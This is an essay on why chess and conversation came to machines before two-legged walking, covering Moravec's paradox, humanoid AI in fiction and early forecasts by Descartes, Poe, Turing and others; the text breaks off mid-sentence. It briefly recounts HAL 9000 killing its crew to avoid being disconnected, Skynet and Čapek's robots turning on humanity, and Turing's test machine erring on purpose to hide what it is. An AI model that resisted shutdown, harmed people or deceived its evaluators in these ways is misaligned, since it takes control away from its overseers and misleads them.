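# AI imagined as an electronic human, and why chess and conversation proved easier for machines than walking on two legs

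## The claim and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines that can do what people use their minds for, and the term also refers to the machines themselves. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In the 2020s chatbots, programs that reply to typed messages in ordinary language, began to hold open conversations with anyone who had a web browser. In April 2026 a two-legged robot ran a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record of about 57 minutes (Associated Press, *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record*, 2026).

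Children learn these skills in the opposite order from machines. Most walk at about one, talk in sentences by three and, if someone teaches them, play chess some years later. Someone who imagines AI as an electronic person has some reason to expect machines to pass through the same stages, or at least to expect a machine that can beat a grandmaster to be able to walk across a room.

People often combine two claims. The first is that the public pictures AI as an electronic human, a being of metal and circuits that walks, talks, reasons and wants things as people do. The second is that this picture misled people about which abilities machines would gain first. The second claim needs much more evidence, because many people enjoy films about robots without having a view on whether walking or chess is harder to build. It holds only if people expected a particular order, the actual order was different,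 and the picture of the electronic human contributed to the mistake. A researcher who expected chess to be harder to automate than walking, because chess is hard for people, was also judging machines by a human measure, but may not have been picturing a humanlike robot.

### Moravec's paradox

The best-known statement of the mismatch comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform at an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Later writers turned this remark into a general rule, known as Moravec's paradox, that tasks hard for people, such as chess, are easy for computers, while tasks easy for people, such as walking, are hard for computers. The rule is surprising but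 not logically contradictory.

The rule is much broader than Moravec's sentence, in which he contrasted two mental tests with perception and mobility and did not mention conversation. Under the rule, conversation belongs with walking, since nearly everybody talks without effort. The three dates above fit this, because conversation falls nearer to running than to chess, but three dates are far too few to test a rule.

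Moravec had made the point before, in *Mobile Robots* (1984), which described the first systems to connect a camera and a mechanical arm to a computer, from about 1965. These systems only had to deal with bright blocks on a dark tabletop, and they ran on computers more powerful than those that had already handled chess, geometry and calculus. Even so, the arm found and gripped a block only "sometimes, with luck". The Stanford Cart, a camera on wheels that a large computer steered by remote control, did little better. It moved a metre at a time, with about 15 minutes of computing before each move, and took about five hours to cross a large room, which was as long as its batteries lasted.

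Seven years later the contrast was sharper. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) described two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves. He wrote that roboticists could offer only a complicated and unreliable machine to find and move the actual pieces.

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came to the same view by trying to make a robot stack children's blocks. He and his colleague Seymour Papert began work on the robot, Builder, in the late 1960s. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) recalled that the job took several years and hundreds of small programs. The robot had to pick out its own hand in the camera image and check by touch that a block was where it appeared to be. It also had to avoid reusing blocks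 that were already in the tower it was building, which an adult would hardly count as a problem. Minsky explained the surprise by saying that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Rodney Brooks, also a roboticist at MIT, made the same observation in the 1980s and acted on it by building robots that sensed and moved without reasoning.

All three men had seen robots fail firsthand, so their views count as some evidence. But those views were not entirely independent, because Minsky and Moravec drew partly on the same generation of block-stacking machines.

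Allen Newell, who helped write some of the first AI programs in the 1950s, dismissed a version of the idea before *Mind Children* appeared. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) called it a "myth" that higher reasoning is fairly easy to automate while the abilities people share with animals and use without thinking are very hard. His example of such an ability was recognition, not walking. He traced the belief to a split among researchers between 1955 and 1965. One camp wrote programs that played games, proved theorems and solved puzzles. The other built machines that recognised printed characters, speech and images, work the first camp considered intellectually rather trivial. Newell argued that the myth arose because of this attitude and reversed the ranking, treating recognition as the foundation of intelligence and problem-solving as an add-on.

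Newell gave no evidence in that passage that the belief was false, and he warned readers that he was a "partisan" in parts of the history he was telling. He had spent his career in the problem-solving camp. His remark is better evidence of when the idea was circulating than of whether it was true. If he remembered correctly, people were discussing it some twenty years before Moravec wrote the sentence now associated with it.

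The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has a different complaint in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*: nobody has ever tested the rule. A test would involve rating a sample of tasks by how hard each one is for people and how hard it is for AI, then plotting one rating against the other. Choosing the sample is a problem, and so is rating the tasks, because "hard for AI" can mean several things.

### What "easier" can mean

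A task may count as easier for machines because engineers achieved it earlier, because it took less computation, data and money, or because machines fail at it less often in ordinary conditions.

Dates are the simplest to look up, but they depend heavily on who was trying. Moravec recalled that until the mid-1960s computers were too rare and expensive to use on something as frivolous as a robot. The Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a computer-controlled robot on wheels, in about 1970, but its creators were mainly interested in logical planning and left vision and motor control largely to staff engineers and undergraduates. So chess was ahead of movement partly because it got more attention, though the dates alone don't show how much of the lead this explains.

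The resources a task takes are closer to what most people mean by difficulty, and Moravec tried to estimate one of them, computation. He compared the nerve circuits in the retina that pick out edges and motion with computer programs that did the same work, and estimated that matching a retina would take a billion computations per second. Scaling that up gave him ten trillion for a whole brain. He wrote in 1991 that, by this estimate, an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. These figures extrapolate from one well-understood circuit to the entire brain, so their direction is more reliable than their size. They also leave out data, which can change the comparison considerably. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, while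 building a chatbot takes an enormous quantity of text.

A record is a machine's best performance, and it may be a poor guide to the usual one. *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (Mukherjee, 2026) recounts that 21 robots started the first Beijing robot half marathon, in 2025, and six finished. At the 2026 race, the winner beat the human record, but the Associated Press reported that another robot fell flat at the start line. Anyone thinking of putting such a machine in a warehouse or a kitchen would care more about how often it falls than about its best time over 21 kilometres.

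These measures can disagree, as they do for stacking blocks and playing chess at grandmaster level. Stacking blocks was easier judging by date, since Builder was handling blocks by about 1970 and computers reached grandmaster level nearly twenty years later. But chess was easier judging by failures. The best robots of the early 1970s took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed completely, whereas the grandmaster machines played well enough to rank among the top hundred players in the world.

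Part of the trouble with this example is that the two standards are so far apart. Moravec thought the block-stacking robots often did much worse than a six-month-old baby, which is far below grandmaster level. Anyone who claims that one task is easier than another therefore has to specify how well the machine must do each. Moravec did so in 1988, when he compared adult performance at checkers with only a one-year-old's ability to move about. His claim is therefore stronger than the loose rule people took from it.

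### Words for machines and for tasks

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or ways of thinking to something that is not human. Drivers do it when they call a car stubborn, though they usually don't mean it literally. Engineers do it too. Moravec wrote in 1984 that the Cart was "thinking" for 15 minutes before each move, while a large computer processed camera images. This shorthand is harmless unless someone infers from it that the Cart was hesitating or getting bored.

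Much of today's AI, including chatbots, runs on neural networks. A neural network is a large collection of simple calculating units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes on a new number that depends on the total.

A program sets those weights through a process called training. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the kind of network engineers use to build chatbots, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the piece of text that comes next.

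Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The designers supply a way of scoring what the machine does, rather than the right answer, and behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. In 1991, Moravec illustrated this with a future kitchen robot that can chop beef with either hand and has a number attached to each option. Whenever the robot bangs its elbow, a monitoring program lowers the number for whatever it has just done, and after enough bangs the robot changes hands. Moravec called the monitoring programs "pain" and "pleasure" systems (the quotation marks are his).

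A humanoid robot has a roughly human form, and the ones discussed here move on two legs. Most people picture one when they hear the word "robot", but for a long time that picture poorly matched the industry's robots. In 1984, by Moravec's account, several industry societies used "robot" to mean a mechanical arm. In 1991 he forecast general-purpose robots for factories and homes, but he still expected the first ones to roll on wheels because legs used too much power.

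The last distinction is between closed and open tasks. A closed task has fully stated rules and a clear test of success, and chess is the standard example. In an open task, such as running a household, nobody can list in advance the situations that will come up or what would count as handling them well. Narayanan suggests that feedback may explain much of the difference. A program can play millions of games of chess and learn the result of each immediately, but it can't get such quick feedback on millions of legal arguments. Many tasks fall between the two. A half marathon has a set course and a clock, but a robot running it still has to adapt to the road surface and the other runners.

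People easily confuse this distinction with the one between mind and body. Spray-painting and spot-welding are bodily work, but mechanical arms have done them in factories since the early 1960s, because on an assembly line nearly the same part arrives in nearly the same place every time. Medical diagnosis is mental work, but Moravec complained in 1991 that a diagnosis program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, since it contained no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Comparing a chess computer with a clumsy household robot therefore doesn't show that thinking is easier to automate than moving, because the two machines differ in two ways. The chess computer has no body to control, and the rules of chess cover every situation it can encounter.

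## How fiction makes a machine mind out of a human one

Household robots in fiction rarely have trouble with stairs or anything unexpected, because writers don't have to build them. A writer can start with a person, change a few traits and leave the rest alone, so the robot usually keeps the person's ability to walk across a room.

Writers have long imagined machine minds by altering human ones. In Homer's *Iliad*, from about the eighth century BCE, the smith god Hephaestus has golden servants who look like living girls and have intelligence, strength and a voice. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report by Britain's Royal Society, calls this the oldest known story of something like AI. Homer's servants differ from people only in what they are made of. Modern writers usually take away a trait as well, most often emotion, but the machine is still mostly a person,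 with a body, a voice, pride, resentment and a wish to be free.

### Four machines made by subtraction

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the subtraction is part of the plot. A factory grows robot workers from artificial living matter. The engineer who designed them started from the human body and left out whatever he thought a worker could do without, including the capacity for joy. Later a scientist at the factory makes some of them more like people again, and the robots revolt and kill every human but one. Čapek thus explains the robots' resentment as a human trait that the scientist restored, while later fiction often gives robots resentment without explaining its origin.

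Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke took away the body instead. HAL 9000, the computer in their film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter, speaks in a calm, polite voice and beats one of the astronauts at chess. It is proud of never having made a mistake. When the crew plan to disconnect it, HAL kills all but one of them. As the survivor shuts it down, HAL tells him that it is afraid, then sings a childhood song as its mind goes. The writer Tim Maly remarks in Digital Asia Hub's *Once Upon a Bot* that people generally find this moment poignant.

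Data, an android officer in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–94), has no emotions, yet he wants to become more human. He paints, keeps a cat and, in the episode *The Measure of a Man*, resigns from the service rather than let a scientist take him apart. It isn't obvious why a being without emotions would mind. The writers removed the outward signs of feeling but kept the ambitions and attachments that normally go with it. They also made Data unable to use contractions such as "don't", even though he can discuss anything and replacing "do not" with "don't" is one of the simplest things to program. This limitation makes sense only as a reminder to the audience that he is a machine.

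The killer robot in *The Terminator* (1984) lacks more human traits than Data does. A character who has fought such robots warns that they feel no pity, remorse or fear. This one still walks, talks, rides a motorcycle and imitates other people's voices, and it looks like Arnold Schwarzenegger, the bodybuilder who plays it. Skynet, the military computer network that sends it, has no body, but it has a motive that a human tyrant could have. It tries to wipe people out because it sees them as a threat.

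Imagining a human with something removed can produce a good character, but it is a poor way to predict a machine. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online essay from If Anyone Builds It about common mistakes in predicting AI, illustrates the problem with a 1966 episode of *Star Trek*. Mr Spock, an alien devoted to logic, loses a game of three-dimensional chess to his human captain and complains that the captain's inspired play was illogical. The scriptwriters created Spock the way fiction creates machine minds. They took a human player, removed the passion and assumed that the creative moves would go with it. That would be a reasonable guess about a person who had lost all feeling, but a machine that never used feeling to find its moves can play creatively without it, just as a robot arm can move without blood.

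### "Robbie" and the machine that could only talk

Unlike most writers, Isaac Asimov dated his inventions. In "Robbie", the first story in *I, Robot* (1950), a company sells a metal nursemaid in 1996. Robbie looks after eight-year-old Gloria. He plays hide-and-seek with her, outruns her and then slows to a crawl just before the goal so that she can win. He carries her across a field on his shoulders while she pretends that he is a spaceship. Near the end he snatches her out of the path of a tractor without breaking stride, before the human overseers can stop it. He then puts his arms round her gently, though they can bend a two-inch steel bar. No real robot of 1996 came close to this combination of skills.

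Robbie cannot speak, however. He nods, mimes and asks for the story of Cinderella by drawing a semicircle in the air. When Gloria's parents get rid of him and take her to New York to forget him, she slips away in a museum to ask the Talking Robot where he is. The Talking Robot is an immobile mass of wires and coils covering 25 square yards. An engineer passes on only the questions he considers suitable, and the robot can answer with the square of fourteen or the atomic weight of sodium. When Gloria asks about a robot "just like you", it cannot cope with the idea that it might be one of a class of similar things, and half a dozen of its coils burn out. The first robot that can both move around and speak does not arrive until 2002, and the early models are about twelve feet high, clumsy and "not much good".

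In Asimov's timetable, therefore, robots can run, catch and handle things carefully years before they can speak. A well-informed author could present this order of difficulty to his readers without it seeming absurd. The real order was nearly the opposite, since people were chatting with computers before anyone could buy a robot to look after a child.

Robbie cannot speak, but he understands everything Gloria tells him. He follows the plot of a fairy tale, has a favourite, and sees through her when she pretends not to know what he wants. He can already do most of what is hard about conversation. The Talking Robot has a voice but cannot cope with a child's question. Asimov apparently treated understanding as part of having a mind, and speech as an extra piece of equipment. The story is evidence that he expected machines to walk before they could speak, but not that he expected them to struggle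 with language.

Asimov also had dramatic reasons for making the robot silent. Gloria's father tells his wife to think of Robbie as a dog, and a nursemaid who can't talk is touching in much the way a loyal dog is. Some of the timetable may have been added after the story first appeared in 1940 as "Strange Playfellow". According to the fan-written encyclopedia TV Tropes, Asimov nearly doubled the story's length for the book. His additions included a glimpse of the young Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist whose memories link the stories and supply many of the dates.

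Calvin recalls that once robots could talk they "became more human and opposition began". Labour unions and religious groups objected, and most governments banned robots on Earth for anything except research. People in the book had put up with a machine that could run, play and look after children, but found one that could also talk much harder to accept. This fits the old idea that language is the mark of a mind.

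*2001* came out 18 years after *I, Robot* and nearly reverses its order of skills. HAL talks fluently and plays chess well, while the film has no walking robot. Anyone who took HAL as a forecast would have got the order of the three skills roughly right, although open conversation arrived some twenty years later than in the film. A reader of Asimov and a viewer of Kubrick could therefore have come away with opposite expectations.

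### Minds without human bodies

HAL is one of many humanlike machines in stories. Medieval Europeans told of scholars such as Roger Bacon, who had supposedly made a bronze head that could answer any question. In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), the AI runs on a mainframe and can take on several personalities, male and female. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, AIs called Minds run enormous spaceships and govern a civilisation. The Royal Society describes the novels as the most sustained picture in fiction of a society under benevolent AI. The Minds have no human form, but they have a sense of humour and are proud of it.

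Murray Leinster's short story "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) departs further from the human model. A "logic" is a household terminal with a screen and a keyboard, connected to a shared store of information. Because of a manufacturing fault, one of them, Joe, begins to answer any question, including how to commit crimes without getting caught. Joe has no malice, and the repairman who tells the story points out that Joe is nothing like the ambitious robots people read about, who decide that humanity is inefficient and must be wiped out. So by 1946 the rebellious robot was familiar enough for a writer to make fun of it. Even so, the repairman gives the terminal a man's name and calls it "he".

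Stanisław Lem tried harder than almost anyone to imagine a mind that wasn't human. His *Golem XIV* consists largely of lectures by a military supercomputer that has lost interest in war. It has no settled personality and adopts one when it has to deal with people. In the Nautilus interview *Making AI More Human* (2026), Nina Beguš, a Berkeley researcher who studies AI and literature, names Lem as one of the rare authors who consistently imagine nonhuman minds. She is struck by how hard others find this, even in fiction, where nothing prevents them. One of her examples is the film *Ex Machina* (2014), about a humanlike robot called Ava. The director shot a scene meant to show how Ava sees the world, but cut it because he thought it had failed. Audiences instead watch Ava from outside as she passes for a woman.

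### How common each kind is

To find out how typical any of these machines are, somebody has to collect a sample and count. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, worked with six critics and a writer from Japan's association of science fiction and fantasy writers to choose 115 AIs from works that appeared between 1912 and 2019. Two experts rated each AI on features such as language, consciousness and human shape, using a five-step scale from 0 to 1. An animal-like machine, for example, scored 0.25 for human shape. Their ratings agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers then used a statistical method to group AIs with similar scores, and settled on four groups.

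| Group | Number of AIs | Human shape | Consciousness | Language | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.97 | Astro Boy, several robots in *I, Robot* |
| Buddy | 26 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.74 | HAL 9000 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.95 | Skynet |
| Machine | 18 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |

The scores are averages for each group. The human group is the largest, with 40 percent of the sample. Consciousness is far more common than a human shape, and 97 of the 115 AIs, or 84 percent, belong to groups that average above 0.8 for it. Only the machine group lacks it, and the AIs in that group tend to be inflexible devices that do damage because they can't adapt. Writers in this sample were much more willing to give up the human body than the human mind, and when they gave up the mind they usually made the machine stupid too.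 Many people would now describe a chess program as intelligent but not conscious, a combination that hardly fits any of the four groups.

These shares are not reliable estimates for all of science fiction. The experts looked for variety, and when several AIs were alike they kept the original. That rule probably removed many ordinary humanoid robots, so 40 percent may be too low. All but eight of the AIs came from Japan or the United States, and only seven first appeared in films. In a 2025 study, by comparison, Peiro, Loup and Aroles found 113 films about AI in the Internet Movie Database alone.

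The other large surveys dealt with different questions. The Royal Society found a strong tendency towards humanoid machines in fiction, but its report is based on four workshops where more than 150 experts discussed stories without counting them. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, some of them nonfiction, and sorted people's hopes and fears about AI into four pairs. For example, they paired the hope for a life free of work with the fear of becoming redundant, and the hope for power over others with the fear that the machines will rebel. These categories cover what a machine might do for people or to them, and provide little information about its shape.

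Pictures of AI outside fiction follow similar conventions. In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave and Dihal discussed the stock images that illustrate articles about AI, alongside film robots and virtual assistants. They argued that all of these portray AI mostly as white, through the colour of the plastic or the features of the face. People can see a race in a machine only if it looks at least somewhat human.

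The best evidence of what the public has in mind, which the fiction itself doesn't establish, is a survey of British adults. *Scary Robots* (2019) asked them what they thought AI was before giving them a definition. About 42 percent offered a plausible account, and 25 percent thought it meant robots. So the electronic human, or at least the robot, was a common picture of AI before chatbots became popular, though most respondents didn't equate AI with robots.

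### Why the human model lasts

Film and television have reason to prefer humanoid machines because they employ actors. The Royal Society gives the example of the series *Westworld*, whose viewers easily identify with the robots because human actors play them and express human emotions. Using actors also helps to explain why walking seems so easy on screen. An actor in a robot costume has known how to walk since early childhood, while the robot's speech takes more work because someone has to write the lines.

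Actors can't be the whole explanation, because novelists don't need them. Of the 115 AIs in the study by Osawa and colleagues, 93 first appeared in novels and 22 in comics, films or plays, so at least 24 of the 46 AIs in the human group came from novels.

Another reason is that authors often invent robots to do jobs that people used to do. C-3PO in *Star Wars* is a translator and diplomat, and Hephaestus's golden women replace human servants, so it's natural enough for them to look like the people they stand in for. Housework was the most common task in Osawa's human group.

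A story also has to give its characters something to want. A program that schedules deliveries perfectly for ten years would be useful, but it would give a story little plot. Dihal makes a related point in a lecture on why people find it so hard to be neutral about intelligent machines. People hope for a machine that can be a companion, a carer or a capable servant, and imagining one means giving it humanlike qualities, which would also let it refuse. An author can build a story around a robot that can love a child, because it can presumably also decide that it would rather not look after one.

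Readers and viewers help authors give machines human minds. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that people predict what others will do by imagining themselves in their place, which works best when the other mind is similar to their own. The essay's example is the covers of old pulp magazines, on which bug-eyed monsters from space carry off beautiful women, though nobody had worked out why a giant insect would be attracted to a woman. The essay guesses that the illustrators found the women attractive and didn't consider that the insect might not. The machines in *The Matrix* are supposed to be cold and logical, yet they react to human emotion with disgust, which is also an emotion.

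That account of how people predict minds is mostly argument, but a well-known experiment shows how readily people treat things as if they had minds. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short animated film and asked them to write down what happened. In the film, two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle that has a flap like a door. Only one student described it almost entirely in terms of shapes. Although the shapes had no faces or voices, their movement alone led the other students to describe them as living beings, usually people, who chased, fought and hid from one another.

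The students didn't necessarily believe that a triangle had feelings, since "The big one is chasing the little one" may be the shortest way to describe the film. But people can also feel sorry for an object they know has no feelings. In Digital Asia Hub's essay, Maly recalls an Ikea advertisement that uses the camera and music to make viewers pity an old lamp that its owner has left out in the rain. A man then walks into the picture and tells them they are crazy because the lamp has no feelings, which many of them already knew.

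With chatbots, language sets off the habit, as researchers had already seen in the 1960s with a simple program called ELIZA. In 2023, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 American adults how capable ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, was of having experiences. In results published in 2024, 67 percent chose a point on the scale above "clearly not", and people who used ChatGPT more often gave higher ratings. Since even the mildest doubt counted towards the 67 percent, the survey doesn't show that two thirds of Americans believed ChatGPT was conscious. But most respondents weren't willing to rule it out for a machine with no face or body, which makes HAL a better guide to their reactions than Robbie.

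### Stories about servants and children

Defenders of science fiction can fairly reply that most of these stories were never forecasts. Čapek's *R.U.R.* is about what happens when people treat other people as equipment, and Osawa and colleagues read its robots as a reflection of slave labour and racial discrimination. *Frankenstein* is about a man who makes a living creature and refuses to take responsibility for it. "Robbie" is largely about a mother who worries that her daughter loves a machine more than other children. The literary scholar Stefan Lampadius, whom Grosser (2023) quotes in *Humans and Representations of AI in (Science) Fiction*, argues that the artificial human is there to help define the real one. If he is right, complaining that Čapek misjudged the difficulty of walking misses the purpose of the play.

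Asimov didn't claim to be predicting. In *The Complete Robot*, written 43 years after his first robot story, he recalled that he had been certain real robots would not come. He noted with some satisfaction that the robots in Japanese car factories were "in a way" what he had envisaged, since engineers had built them for specific jobs and with safety features. He conceded that they were much less intelligent than his and "not even humanoid".

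The reply refutes the charge that these authors were bad forecasters, but it leaves open whether readers took the stories as forecasts or engineers took them as designs. Some engineers plainly took ideas from them. The company iRobot named itself after Asimov's book, though its best-known product, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is a disc on wheels. Chiba University in Japan drew on his Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid his robots to harm people, when it wrote a charter for real robots. Asimov had used the laws mainly for plots in which they lead to unexpected results.

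Beguš (2025) argues in *Artificial Humanities* that AI developed in a humanlike direction partly because of the stories people already knew, above all the Greek myth of Pygmalion, a sculptor who falls in love with his statue of a woman. She thinks humanlike AI in fiction often limits what people can imagine when it could expand it. Engineers also had other reasons to build machines that talk. Most people would rather ask a question in ordinary language than learn a computer's commands, and that would probably be true even if nobody had ever told the story of Pygmalion. But a talking machine doesn't need a woman's name or a personality, and those more likely came from fiction than from engineering.

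Evidence about ordinary people is weaker. A Hungarian review of research, *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction* (2026), concluded that such stories serve as a frame of reference for thinking about AI and robots, but that their effect on lay people is complex and depends heavily on context. Stories can also correct a mistaken fear. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) points out that spelling out a frightening scenario lets the public examine it and decide that it isn't plausible.

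When authors invent a machine by starting with a person and taking traits away, they treat human abilities as a package, so a machine with a mind also gets balance, eyesight and skilled hands unless the plot requires otherwise. Someone who knew AI only through Robbie, Data and the Terminator would have little reason to think that walking is hard for a machine.

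## What people expected machines to find hard

Fiction shows what authors found easy to imagine, which is weaker evidence of what people expected than a forecast is. Philosophers and scientists sometimes wrote down what they thought a machine could never do, or what it would do by a certain year. They wrote a great deal about language, chess and mathematics, and very little about walking.

### Descartes and Poe

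The French philosopher René Descartes thought animals were a kind of machine. In part five of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he wrote that if someone built a machine with the organs and outward shape of a monkey, nobody could tell it from a real one. He thought two things would expose a machine in human shape. It could never arrange words to answer whatever people said to it, which even the dullest person can do. And though it might do some things as well as people or better, it would fail at others, because it would need a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action. People have reason, which he called a "universal instrument" that serves in every situation.

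Descartes could imagine a machine that spoke, such as one that asked what you wanted when you touched it in one place and cried out that you were hurting it when you touched it in another. Many talking dolls have since worked this way. But he thought no machine could reply sensibly to whatever was said to it, which is roughly what people now mean by open conversation.

Descartes considered walking mechanical. Replying in 1641 to critics of his *Meditations*, he wrote that people can walk and sing without attending to what they are doing, and that someone who falls throws out their hands to protect their head without reasoning about it. He was explaining animals and reflexes, not how to build machines. He believed that God had made these bodies and that they were far better ordered than anything people could invent, so calling an ability mechanical did not imply that people could build a machine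 that had it.

Descartes's second test covers more than conversation, since a machine that could deal only with situations that suited its parts would also fail in a kitchen. His own example of a machine that outdoes people was a clock, which keeps time better than anyone can by judgement. Keeping time is about as closed a task as there is, so he separated closed tasks from open ones at least as much as he separated the body from the mind.

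Edgar Allan Poe came closer to ranking the tasks. His essay *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836) is about the Turk, a life-size figure in Turkish dress that sat at a cabinet and had been beating people at chess since about 1770. Poe began with clockwork marvels, including a mechanical duck and a toy coach with moving horses and passengers, made for the young Louis XIV. He found the English inventor Charles Babbage's calculating machine far more impressive, and he thought a machine that really played chess would be incomparably more impressive still.

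Poe reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but no move in chess determines the next, so a mind must be directing the Turk. A chess player was indeed hiding in the cabinet, but Poe's argument was wrong. A machine can work through the possible moves and choose one even though the rules don't determine which move to play. He also argued that a genuine machine would win every game, because whoever discovered how to make a machine play could extend the same principle until it never lost, but early chess programs often lost.

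Poe ranked moving figures lowest, arithmetic in the middle and chess highest. The figures he had in mind only repeated a fixed set of motions, so he wasn't comparing chess with crossing an unfamiliar room.

### The first computer scientists

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out much of the theory behind the modern computer, considered building a complete electronic human but decided against it. His 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, *Intelligent Machinery*, describes replacing every part of a man with machinery. The machine would have television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and mechanical hands, plus an electronic brain that might control the body from a distance. To learn things for itself, it would have to roam the countryside, where Turing thought it would be a serious danger to ordinary citizens. He called this probably the "sure" way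 to produce a thinking machine, but much too slow and impractical.

Turing proposed to see what a brain could do with little or no body. He listed five fields to try: games such as chess, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Games and cryptography appealed to him because they need little contact with the outside world. He thought learning a language would be the most impressive of the five, since it is the most human, but feared it depended "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible".

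Turing left the body out deliberately, because he expected it to be expensive and difficult. He overestimated how much a machine would need to see and move about before it could learn to use language, which is the opposite of the mistake people usually describe. Today's chatbots learned mainly from text. He correctly expected chess to come before conversation, and his main reason for expecting this was also correct.

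Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing designed a test that ignored the body. In the Turing test, a judge converses by text with a machine and a person, without seeing, touching or hearing either, and must tell which is which. Turing saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by giving it "artificial flesh". In his sample questions, the judge asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The imagined player declines to write the sonnet, takes about 30 seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred. Turing explained that a machine built for this game would make mistakes on purpose, since a quick and perfect answer would reveal it as a machine.

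Turing wanted the machine to imitate human weaknesses at arithmetic, but he did not require it to have a human shape. He didn't want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in "beauty competitions", or a person for losing a race against an aeroplane. He was choosing what to test and made no prediction there about walking. He did make one about conversation, expecting that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questions.

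The American researchers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958) that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They were judging chess by how highly people regarded it. They also thought a program would need to select promising moves somewhat as good players do, because there were far too many possible continuations to examine them all.

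But they expected machines to master chess soon. In a lecture that Simon gave in 1957 and published with Newell the following year, he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. He gave the same deadline for a computer to prove an important new mathematical theorem and to compose music that critics found valuable. Chess took forty years. Two of the best-known experts had been too optimistic, though people often retell the history as if the experts had expected chess to be nearly impossible. Someone who thinks chess is the mark of a mind can still expect machines to master it soon, if they also expect machines to have minds soon.

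Researchers were just as optimistic about sight. In July 1966, Seymour Papert at MIT wrote *The Summer Vision Project*, a short plan for the laboratory's summer workers to build a significant part of a visual system by the end of August. They would first write programs to separate simple objects, such as balls and bricks, from the background of a camera image, and then move on to cups, tools and cigarette packets. The final goal was to name the objects by matching them with a stored vocabulary. Engineers needed decades to do this reliably with ordinary photographs.

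Papert's plan covered only part of a visual system and a small set of objects, so it was more modest than the story people often tell, in which a professor asks a student to solve vision over the summer. Still, he gave a group of summer workers two months for it, so he can't have expected the job to occupy a field for decades. The plan is probably the clearest written example from the period of researchers underestimating something that every toddler can do.

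In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrongly guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. Some program might eventually do so, he wrote, but it would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person. Asked to play chess, it might reply that it was bored with the game and would rather talk about poetry.

Hofstadter assumed, as novelists do, that human abilities come together. His imaginary champion had to be able to get bored because human champions could. Kasparov had said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him. After Deep Blue won a game against him in 1996, Hofstadter withdrew his own prediction. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He added that this didn't make Kasparov a shallow thinker, because a machine could play chess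 without deep thinking just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

In his retraction, he kept the connection between thought and general intelligence but stopped counting chess as part of it. This was reasonable, though critics of AI research have often been accused of doing the same whenever a machine succeeds. He had predicted that a champion program would also be able to discuss poetry, and Deep Blue couldn't.

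### Whether anyone said that walking would be easy

None of these writers predicted that a two-legged robot would be easy to build. The usual evidence that researchers took walking for granted comes from Rodney Brooks, looking back on the early decades in *Flesh and Machines* (2002). He wrote that, judging by the projects they chose, early AI researchers equated intelligence with what highly educated male scientists found challenging, such as chess, proving theorems and solving algebra problems. In his account, they didn't think it took intelligence to tell a coffee cup from a chair, walk on two legs or find the way from the bedroom to the living room.

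Brooks's account describes what researchers considered intelligent, but a person can believe that walking takes no intelligence and still expect it to be very hard to engineer. He also had a stake in the matter, because he had spent the 1980s arguing that his colleagues were working on the wrong problems. Still, the way Shakey's creators delegated motor control supports his account. It suggests that they gave movement low status, and perhaps that they expected routine work to solve it.

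Most other writers did not mention walking, and it is hard to tell why. They may have thought it was easy, that it was a job for mechanical engineers, or that it was too far off to be worth discussing. Turing partly held the last view, though readers who had only his 1950 paper might well have assumed he held the first.

Two predictions about mach

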